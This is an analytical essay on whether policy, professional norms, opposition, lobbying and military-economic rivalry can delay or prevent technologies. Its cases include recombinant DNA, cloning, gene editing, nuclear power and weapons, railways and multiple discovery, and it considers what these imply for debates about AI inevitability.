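Economists can test whether a policy changed the direction of research by comparing the fields or countries it affected with those it didn't. They have no such comparison for the world's total output of inventions. Ideas cross borders, so a country that didn't adopt the policy may still benefit from it, and other events change the total at the same time.

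When researchers move between fields, the transfer can also look like growth. If two fields have 100 researchers each and a government subsidy draws ten people from one to the other, the subsidised field has 110 and the other has 90. A simple comparison shows a gap of 20, although the total is still 200. To avoid this problem, Furman and colleagues chose RNA interference over other stem-cell research as their main comparison. That helped them measure the effect on embryonic stem-cell work, but they could not use it to measure what the people who left the field did instead.

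Counts of patents, exhibits and papers are tolerable measures of invention within a field, where one item is roughly like another. Adding them up across the economy assumes that a better margarine counts as much as a better engine. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each invention.

The total will probably also respond slowly, because training a scientist takes years. When a government suddenly spends more on research, part of the money therefore raises the pay of existing scientists. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that this effect was large in the United States, and that studies which ignore it may overstate the benefits of research spending by 30% to 50%.

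The best evidence on the other side comes from defence budgets, which change for reasons that mostly have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used these changes to study industries in several rich countries and firms in France. When government funding for research in an industry rose by 10%, private funding rose by 5% to 6%. Research employment rose too, so the money did not all go on higher pay. Productivity also rose, and private research in the same industry increased in other countries. This is fair evidence that public money can increase the amount of research. The new staff may still have come from industries that received less, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

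Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, thinks that policy can have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually. The evidence on timing is good for single fields, such as penicillin and solar power, and thin for technology as a whole. Many forecasts depend only on a single field. If engineers leave engines for batteries, car research as a whole changes direction, but battery research speeds up, and that matters to anyone predicting battery prices. A forecaster of solar costs in 2000 needed to know what the German parliament would do next, but not which other industries would lose engineers as a result.

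## How norms, opponents and threatened industries delay a technology

The German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power within two years of guaranteeing a price for solar electricity. Later governments changed the timetable more than once, and the last three reactors closed in 2023. According to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the decision but calls it irreversible, because the plants' owners say demolition is too far along.

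Scientists and firms, as well as voters, can hold a technology back. Scientists sometimes refuse to do work that their profession considers dangerous or wrong, and firms that would lose customers lobby governments for protection. These groups have different motives and powers, so what works for one may not work for another.

### Scientists who hold back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with such DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions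 in proportion to the danger, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but they kept a few of the riskiest experiments off limits.

The pause lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists working with a new company, Genentech, had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The episode may have delayed the field by a year or so. Biologists found it easy to stop because their rivals had stopped too and everyone expected to start again soon. They were deciding how to do the work safely, and few considered giving it up.

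Scientists have held back from cloning people for much longer. A Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, in 1997. Many governments then banned cloning babies, and nearly thirty years later nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. But few people have had much reason to break the bans. The Scottish team got one lamb from 277 attempts. When scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys, which are much closer to humans, they put 79 embryos into surrogate mothers and got two living infants. A doctor who tried this with people would need dozens of women to carry pregnancies, nearly all of which would fail, and the clients could usually have a child in some other way.

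Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit, is a harder test of professional norms. The main tool, CRISPR, became cheap and widely available soon after its invention in 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, trying to disable a gene called CCR5 to protect them from HIV. A third child followed. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime.

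The norm failed within six years of the tool's invention, when nobody was enforcing it. It has held better since, with criminal law to back it. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and none expressly allowed them. In 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, but later that year a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely. At the beginning of 2026, the three children from He's experiment were still the only ones publicly known to have come from edited embryos.

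Demand for heritable editing is also low, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can test several embryos and choose an unaffected one. The norm doesn't restrict other gene editing either. In 2023 British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, which edits patients' blood cells without affecting their children. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of a norm's strength. Biologists have gone without human cloning for decades, but few of them wanted to do it, and they had stopped work they badly wanted to do for only seven months.

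### Why nuclear power became expensive

Opponents of nuclear power have won rules that raise its cost and, in places such as Taiwan, outright bans. *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Taiwan's authoritarian government built reactors quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, with little regard for local opposition, so people who wanted democracy came to associate nuclear power with the old regime. The Democratic Progressive Party made opposition to nuclear power part of its identity. After returning to power in 2016, the party promised to close every reactor by 2025 and did so.

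The effect of costly rules is harder to measure, because costs can rise for many other reasons. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that the cost of new capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, and in three of the four most widely used designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

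They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The engineers who kept the government's cost database blamed new safety rules, but also companies' reactions to the rules, designs that changed during construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. In interviews, skilled workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

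Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor, to separate these causes. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and supervision that interrupted work on site, another 30% to research and development, and the remaining 40% or so to construction work becoming less productive for other reasons.

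The first figure probably understates the cost of safety. Much of the research and development share comes from a new Westinghouse design that uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency but needs a much thicker steel shell. Westinghouse wanted the plant to be both safer and simpler, so nobody can say how much of the extra steel is due to regulation. The estimate also covers only the building's direct costs, which were 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and the causes may differ elsewhere in the plant.

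Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two model plants from 1987, one with typical American costs and one that builders had managed unusually well. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer. They attribute 41% of the extra cost to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. Most of the regulator's share is the cost of redoing work that crews had started before the design was complete. The shares are sensitive to the assumptions, and the subcontractors' share rises to 38% if they are of medium competence instead of slightly better. A bigger limitation is that both plants entered service in the same country in the same year, so the comparison leaves out whatever the safety rules cost every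 plant.

Neither study estimates how many of the rules existed because of public opposition, and regulators also respond to accidents and to faults that engineers find. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) comes closer, finding that political conditions in American states correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants. Worldwide, nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants tend to cost more and take longer to build where political power is less centralised, especially in democracies. A likely reason is that local permits give opponents more chances to object, as people fighting data centres have found more recently.

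Experience in China and South Korea shows that nuclear construction costs do not have to rise. According to Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, these costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that costs in South Korea fell about 40% from the first reactor to the latest. Outsiders have checked few of the Asian figures, but the gap between these two countries and the United States and France is large.

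Liu and colleagues attribute China's low reactor costs to stable rules, low-interest state loans and locally made parts, some of which cost half as much as imports. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, roughly half the time French or American builders need. China's government can ignore protesters more easily than an elected one, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for its low costs, because French governments pushed through a large nuclear programme despite protests and costs still rose. Liu and colleagues attribute that rise to France's decision to abandon a proven American design for its own.

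Opposition grew after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared 34 countries that have had reactors. The average democracy added roughly 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it, a much larger fall than in other countries. Some of this slowdown would have happened without the accident, because a reactor often opens a decade after a utility orders it, and American utilities had stopped ordering by the end of the 1970s. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a related working paper, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have reduced openings immediately.

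The opponents also had help from industry. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who had received more money from fossil fuel companies tended to vote against nuclear power, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. The American donations did not necessarily change any votes, since the companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds, but the industry had an obvious interest in the outcome.

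### Industries with something to lose

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that threatened industries turn to politics because they would lose in the market. A new technology destroys the value of equipment that is useful only with the old one. When a railway opens beside a river, for instance, the owner of a coal barge loses customers to the cheaper service and can do little else with his barge. He therefore has to use what Mokyr calls "non-market mechanisms", such as a new law or a sympathetic official. Milner and Solstad quote this argument in *Technological Change and the International System* and list some of the ways a government can help him, including import restrictions, monopolies and safety standards that newcomers cannot meet.

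Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, built a model that predicts when an old industry can block a new technology by lobbying. In the model, the industry needs profits large enough to pay for lobbying and politicians it can persuade cheaply, and the new technology must be only moderately better than the old one. Suppose a barge carries a ton of coal for £10, and regulation adds £3 to a railway's costs. A railway that could have carried the coal for £8 now needs £11 and loses the business, but one that could have carried it for £2 is still cheaper than the barge.

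Nobody has good records of two centuries of lobbying, so Comin and Hobijn tested the model indirectly, with data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. If lobbies cause the delays, governments that are easy to lobby should be especially slow to adopt technologies with a close older competitor, whereas other failings of a bad government might slow down every technology. The telephone, for example, competed with the telegraph. The telegraph itself had no close competitor, because it cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no regulation could have made the post competitive.

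They illustrate the comparison with railways. China and Portugal both had undemocratic governments in the late nineteenth century, but China had extensive water transport and Portugal, in their account, had no navigable rivers. Chinese boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal, fought the railways. Officials refused permits, and opponents blew up bridges. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of track, while Portugal, with about a hundredth of the area, had almost three times as much. Belgium also had canals, but its government was more democratic and it built railways quickly.

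The real history is less tidy. Portugal did have river traffic, such as the boats that carried port wine down the Douro, and many Chinese officials opposed railways because they feared foreign control. For the full dataset, Comin and Hobijn relied on an equation instead. Without its constant and error term, it is

y = D + β1·X + β2·R + β3·(I × R)

y is how widely a country uses a technology at a given date, and D is the typical level of use for that technology at that date. X covers income, schooling and electricity production, and R describes the country's institutions. I is 1 for a technology with a close older competitor and 0 for any other. β2 is the effect of institutions on the use of every technology, and β3 is the extra effect on those with a close older competitor. Comin and Hobijn attribute this extra effect to lobbies.

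In the study, all four institutions tested had a larger effect on technologies with an older competitor than on those without one. Democracy and effective courts sped up these technologies more, while military rule and a more independent legislature slowed them down more.

Milner and Solstad cite Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in technology diffusion. In their 2006 draft, Comin and Hobijn calculated this figure only for technologies with an older competitor. After they removed each technology's typical course over time, a variance of 0.9 remained, and the extra effect of institutions accounted for 0.46 of it, or about half. The estimate therefore measures the influence of institutions on these technologies, not the influence of lobbying itself.

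Institutions might also affect these technologies without any lobbying. The technologies with an older competitor include cars, telephones, radios and televisions, which households buy, while the rest include telegrams, newspapers and industrial robots. A military government that reduced household spending could therefore produce a similar pattern. Comin and Hobijn partly address this by letting income affect the two groups differently, and most of their results survive. But they apply a rating of each country's courts from the early 1980s to the whole two centuries, and the effect of democracy falls by about 50% when they look only at changes within countries over time. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2009) still conclude that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption, which is probably right, but the estimate of "half" is too exact.

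The assumption that an industry of many small producers cannot lobby also looks doubtful. American dairy farms were numerous and mostly small, but dairy farmers had votes, and in 1886 they persuaded Congress to tax margarine. Many states also banned makers from colouring it yellow. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and by the end of the 1950s Americans were eating more margarine than butter.

Margarine eventually succeeded, as every new technology does in Comin and Hobijn's model, which assumes that regulation can delay a better product but not stop it permanently. The model also implies that threatened firms would struggle to block a technology as superior as those in forecasts of sudden transformation, though they might delay earlier versions that were only slightly better than existing technology. The data measure adoption, so they cannot show whether lobbies slowed invention. A country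 that protects its old industries may fall behind while inventors continue their work elsewhere, which is how Mokyr explains why no country has led in technology for long.

### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, limited or abandoned, though he said that many needed much more analysis. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describes about twenty. For centuries nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

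Many of the technologies were easy to replace. The United States abandoned a plan to reflect radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, and communications satellites soon did the job better. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. Other technologies never worked well. Engineers could not protect the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft from radiation without making the aircraft extremely heavy. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range.

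Some of the technologies Maas includes were only late. He suggests that early funding choices may have held back neural networks by decades, but they are now the basis of almost all advanced AI. Another is the flying shuttle, a weaving device invented in 1733 that could have been made thousands of years earlier. It was late because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone restrained it.

Maas anticipates some of these objections. He warns that people tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable, even when those who abandoned it thought it was viable. He also argues that his survey may undercount such cases, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. Both points are fair, but failed opposition, such as a petition that changed nothing, is easy to forget too. Maas doesn't claim that his cases transfer easily to AI. He thinks restraint was more likely when a project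 had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it or when the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

The collection doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Maas looked for successes. 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if opponents had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 4% if they had tried to stop 4,000. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers would have to choose the technologies without looking at the outcomes. For example, they could take every technology that a national parliament debated banning between 1950 and 2000, then check what happened to each.

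A list of technologies that met opposition would probably include in vitro fertilisation. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on it, partly on ethical grounds, and several prominent scientists objected to it. Edwards and Steptoe found private money, the first baby was born in 1978, and millions more have been born since. Unlike human cloning, it worked well enough after a few years, and many couples wanted it. Genetically modified crops would be a mixed case, because opponents have kept them out of most European fields while farmers in the Americas plant them widely. A list that went further back would include the textile machines that English workers known as Luddites broke in the 1810s. The Luddites could not vote, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

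Researchers would also need to record what people at the time expected of each technology, what substitutes they had, where opponents succeeded and for how many years. They would need a comparison group of similar technologies that nobody opposed, because many inventions fail without opposition. If 60% of the opposed technologies and 50% of the others disappeared, opposition would explain only about ten of the 60 percentage points. The true effect could be larger if opponents mostly attack technologies that look likely to succeed.

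## Whether important technologies arrive whatever a society chooses

Determinists hold that politics can delay an important technology or change its details but cannot prevent it. They can accept that boat owners and officials kept railways out of China for decades, because China eventually built them. They base their view on the observations that inventors working independently often produce the same thing at about the same time, and that states that decline a useful technology tend to lose out to rivals that adopt it.

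### Inventions that several people made

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, a pattern known as multiple discovery. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six men who said they had applied electricity to the railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

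The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is normal, and that a discovery made only once needs explaining. Scientists usually drop a problem when somebody else publishes the answer, so many duplicates never reach print. Surveys support him, including one from 1974 in which Warren Hagstrom questioned 1,718 American academic scientists. 46% said that others had beaten them to a result once or twice, and 16% said it had happened three times or more.

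Patent disputes show how close these races can be. In a study of disputes between rival inventors, both sides had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. The sample includes only inventions with rival claimants, so it cannot show how common rivals are, but it is strong evidence that few such inventions depended on one person. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876 (accounts differ on who was first), and if Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would still have had telephones at about the same time.

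Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled several lists into 1,546 cases. Simonton found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people try for many prizes and each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If the average discovery has μ discoverers, the share with exactly k of them is

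P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The formula makes the ratio of twofold to threefold discoveries equal to 3/μ. Merton's own collection of 264 multiples included 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three, a ratio of about 3.5, so μ is about 0.85. With that average, 36% of the available discoveries have one discoverer, 21% have two or more, and 43% have none.

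Kelly takes the chance pattern as a sign that discoveries are inevitable, because it suggests that one scientist could easily replace another. But the same formula implies that scientists missed more than two-fifths of the discoveries they could have made at the time.

Some problems attract far more people than others, though. If five people on average would solve a problem, the chance that nobody does is only 0.7%. Simonton found that the most eminent scientists took part in the most multiples (Lord Kelvin in 30), probably because they worked on the problems everybody wanted to solve. Determinism is therefore most plausible for the inventions people want most. Even then, the number of people searching depends on who trains and pays them. If budget cuts halve the average to 2.5, the chance that nobody solves the problem rises to 8%.

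Multiple discovery shows what happens if we remove one inventor and leave the rest of society as it was. Bell and Gray lived in the same country under the same patent law, and both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted to do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they arrived at natural selection. If a society sets the problems and supplies the tools, we should expect its members to reach the same answers at about the same time. The list of 148 cases is therefore strong evidence against explaining technology by individual genius, but hardly any evidence against explaining it by laws, markets and education.

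### "Discovered, not forged"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much stronger claim, in *The future of AI is already written*, that physical limits and economic incentives lead humanity to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. In their view, technologies form a tree that is "discovered, not forged", where each invention needs earlier ones, as the telescope needs ground lenses, and somebody makes it soon after the last requirement is in place. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

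Their best example is aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently extracted the metal by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a mineral. The jet engine is a less simple case. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran engines in the spring of 1937, but Whittle had patented his design in 1930 and had tried for years to interest the Air Ministry. The two engines appeared together partly because the British government had declined to fund Whittle's sooner.

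Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model two years later. But they infer the 2020 date from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, so the computing power, the last requirement to be met, was itself something customers had chosen to pay for.

They also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, currency and tax officials, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that the Aztecs could have pushed handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Maya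 had built long, raised roads that would have suited such vehicles.

The wheelbarrow is an even better example than he suggests. Europe had carts for more than four thousand years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages, although any carpenter who could make a cart could have made a wheelbarrow. People could also have built the flying shuttle and the English sawmill, two of Maas's cases, centuries earlier than they did. Chinese printers had movable type four hundred years before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful to them. Drago also mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that calculated the movements of the heavens. As far as anyone knows, nobody built anything as complex for about the next 1,500 years.

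So premodern societies often failed for centuries to make inventions they were capable of making. Modern economies have far more people looking for inventions and reward them better, which is probably why, as Kelly reports, multiple discoveries have become more frequent and closer together in time. The idea that inventions appear as soon as they are possible fits societies that organise themselves to search for them, but fits other societies badly.

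Later in the essay, Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago objects that nobody could disprove this version. If people forgo a technology, supporters can say its advantage was not decisive, and if people adopt it late, supporters can say critics did not wait long enough. Barnett and colleagues argue this way about human cloning, saying that its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. They may be right about cloning. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that a magazine in 1998 imagined it as a year away. But history can be evidence for or against the thesis only if its supporters name the decisive technologies in advance and set a deadline. For AI, they name full automation of work as the technology but set no deadline.

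Their other historical cases are about the spread of existing technologies. Catholic monarchs tried to censor printing, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. All three efforts failed, but in each case outsiders only had to copy something that already worked.

Drago also objects that Mechanize is recruiting, which should be unnecessary if the outcome is fixed. This objection is weak, since an outcome can be certain because many people will work for it. However, Barnett and colleagues describe the real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, so they accept that people can change when it arrives.

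### A second run of history

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce similar creatures if the history of life could be rerun. Clancy asks the same question about technology and thinks that much of it would come out differently. New technologies combine older ones, and there are far too many possible combinations to try them all. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and the few combinations that get an early lead tend to keep it.

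He also sees limits to this variety. Perhaps only a few of the combinations are useful. People can find the same regularities in nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He therefore thinks policy has more influence over when and how the major technologies arrive than over whether they do.

Kelly, a determinist, reaches a similar position. Historians have listed 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but that any particular bulb depended on its maker, the money available and luck. A technology therefore looks more inevitable the more broadly we describe it, and it is easy to switch between broad and narrow descriptions without noticing. For example, someone may show that machines capable of some intellectual work were bound to appear, then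 write as if they had shown that machines would replace every worker.

Nobody can rerun history to check, but Clancy's position fits the cases better than either extreme because it allows for both Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same process and the absence of wheelbarrows in some societies.

### Why rivals adopt what they would rather refuse

Multiple discovery helps explain why a technology becomes available, but not why a society that dislikes it cannot refuse it. The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device only opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

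Dafoe first set out this argument in 2015. A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a neighbour uses it to become richer or stronger, the group eventually has to adopt it too or lose resources to that neighbour. This can happen without anyone wanting it. After several centuries, most surviving societies are ones that adopted what worked, so technology appears to have followed a fixed course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the argument to AI and summarises it as a large-scale constraint that still leaves people free to make uncompetitive choices for a time.

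Dafoe argues that scholars disagree about determinism partly because they work at different scales. Those who study a single workshop or committee find people arguing and choosing, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, while those who compare civilisations over centuries find long, steady trends. Dafoe compares these scholars to scientists who study water. Some show that wind makes ripples and others that thrown stones do, and both groups dismiss a colleague who thinks the Moon raises the sea, although the colleague is right about the tides even without knowing how the Moon causes them.

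The more societies are able to adopt a technology, the less likely they are all to refuse it. Suppose that each society has a 90% chance of refusing a technology for a generation, and that they all decide independently. If only one society is able to adopt it, the chance of refusal is 90%. With ten, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^10, or 35%, and with fifty it is about 0.5%. But societies sometimes imitate one another or keep to a treaty, which makes a general refusal much more likely.

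Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. The government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Japanese guns stopped improving, but Dafoe goes too far in saying the country lost the technology, since lords kept stocks of matchlocks and farmers fired them at wild animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop a future bombardment. The shogunate fell in 1868. The new government sent people abroad to study Western industry, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia at sea.

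Japan's refusal ended abruptly, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but it had lasted for about two centuries, helped by the sea around the country. That delay looks minor in a history of the last thousand years, but a forecaster in 1650 who expected rivalry to give Japan modern artillery by 1700 would have been wrong by more than 150 years.

Economic pressure can work the same way. Britain kept many small local electricity companies, which suited its attachment to local government, until the cost became too high. Parliament approved a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had made the expense clear. This was earlier than Dafoe suggested when he told 80,000 Hours that the arrangement lasted until the Second World War.

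Historians doubt that competition explains this much. By the 1700s Europeans led the world in gunpowder weapons, and many accounts credit the constant wars between European states. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, objects that competition alone cannot explain this lead, because rulers in India also fought constantly. He treats war as a tournament in which a ruler's effort depends on the value of the prize and on how easily he can raise taxes and men. *Myths of military revolution* adds that the innovations usually attributed to this rivalry were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. So even if rivalry pushes states towards useful technology, how strongly it does so depends on their institutions.

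### Two centuries of adoption

If rivalry drives adoption, countries should adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them, because more states can then threaten one another. Milner and Solstad tested this prediction on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

They begin with the lobbying problem that Comin and Hobijn studied. A government chooses how much to support a new technology, from s = 0, where it blocks the technology, to s = 1. In their model it ends up choosing the s that maximises

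3·V(s) + f(s) + c(s)

Here f is the technology's value to established firms, which falls as support rises, and c is its value to consumers, which rises. V, the value of being able to withstand a foreign challenge, counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers would all suffer from a defeat. Suppose that blocking a railway is worth £100 to barge owners and allowing it is worth £80 to their customers. Without a foreign threat, the government blocks it. If danger from abroad makes the railway worth an extra £10 to each of the three, allowing it is worth £110 in total, which is more than the £100 from blocking it, so the government allows it.

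Milner and Solstad measure the spread of power with an index that is common in the study of international relations. Each state's share of world power, π, is the average of its shares of total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, the index is

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where Σπ² is the sum of the squared shares. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of four states where two hold half the power each, it is √[(0.5 − 0.25)/0.75], or about 0.58. The real index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

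When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, the use of new technologies per person grew by an expected 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over 20 years, the higher rate roughly triples the use of a technology, while the lower rate multiplies it by about 2.3. The effect was larger than that of a comparable change in democracy. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a war, made the effect about 20% larger.

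Adoption might also have changed the distribution of power, since new industries make some countries stronger. To see which came first, Milner and Solstad used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past values can do. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, whether they used one year of past data or up to four, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. They accept that the test establishes an order in time but cannot prove a cause.

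The evidence is also weaker than the dataset's more than 80,000 observations suggest, because every country has the same concentration index in a given year. The index moves slowly and its largest jumps came around major wars, so the data cover only a few separate episodes. Something else that changed in the same periods could explain the results. The results do hold in several checks, including removing steel and energy from the index and allowing for the Cold War.

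Swedish railways illustrate how the pressure might work. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to fund railways. Count Adolf von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build them privately but failed to raise the capital both times. Opponents pointed to an expensive, unprofitable canal, and some feared that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, shortly before a new parliamentary session. Parliament soon agreed to pay for main lines, and the politician Johan August Gripenstedt compared railways to fortifications. People had known for years that trains could carry troops, but defence now seemed more important. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

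This is good evidence that fear of war can overcome domestic opposition. It is weaker evidence about the concentration of power, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. Milner and Solstad estimate that a fall of that size would raise the growth of adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war involving Russia, Sweden's old enemy, probably worried parliament more than the worldwide distribution of power did.

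The study's most important limit is that it measures adoption. Most countries import nearly all of their technology, so the results mainly concern how quickly they adopt technology developed elsewhere. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of their 20 technologies. Twenty inventions are too few to rule one out, and the wartime work on penicillin shows that conflict can speed up a particular invention. But the study does not support a general claim that rivalry speeds up invention.

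### Nuclear weapons as a test

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology, because these weapons have no substitute. The science behind them looks close to inevitable. Kelly describes research by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, who found that six teams independently derived the four-factor formula, which shows whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Three of the teams were in the United States, and France, Germany and the Soviet Union had one each. Secrecy kept the teams apart, but all of them could build on research published before the war. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in experiments, and one of those two succeeded in making a bomb.

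The date of the bomb depended much more on politics. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The American government then spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, largely because it feared a German bomb, while German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Without the war, some government would probably still have built one, but it is hard to say which or when. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how the project's success encouraged government and business to spend heavily on sciences with military potential, and cites the historian Alex Roland's argument that people can resist the forces behind military technology.

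The most ambitious attempt at restraint failed because of rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but neither country trusted the other enough to agree. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only country that built its own and then dismantled all of them.

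Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Governments instead gave up most of their weapons programmes. Germany, Japan and South Korea have the industry and the scientists to build a bomb, and all three have nuclear-armed rivals. If countries never held back from a technology that offered an overwhelming military advantage, at least one of these three should have built a bomb by now.

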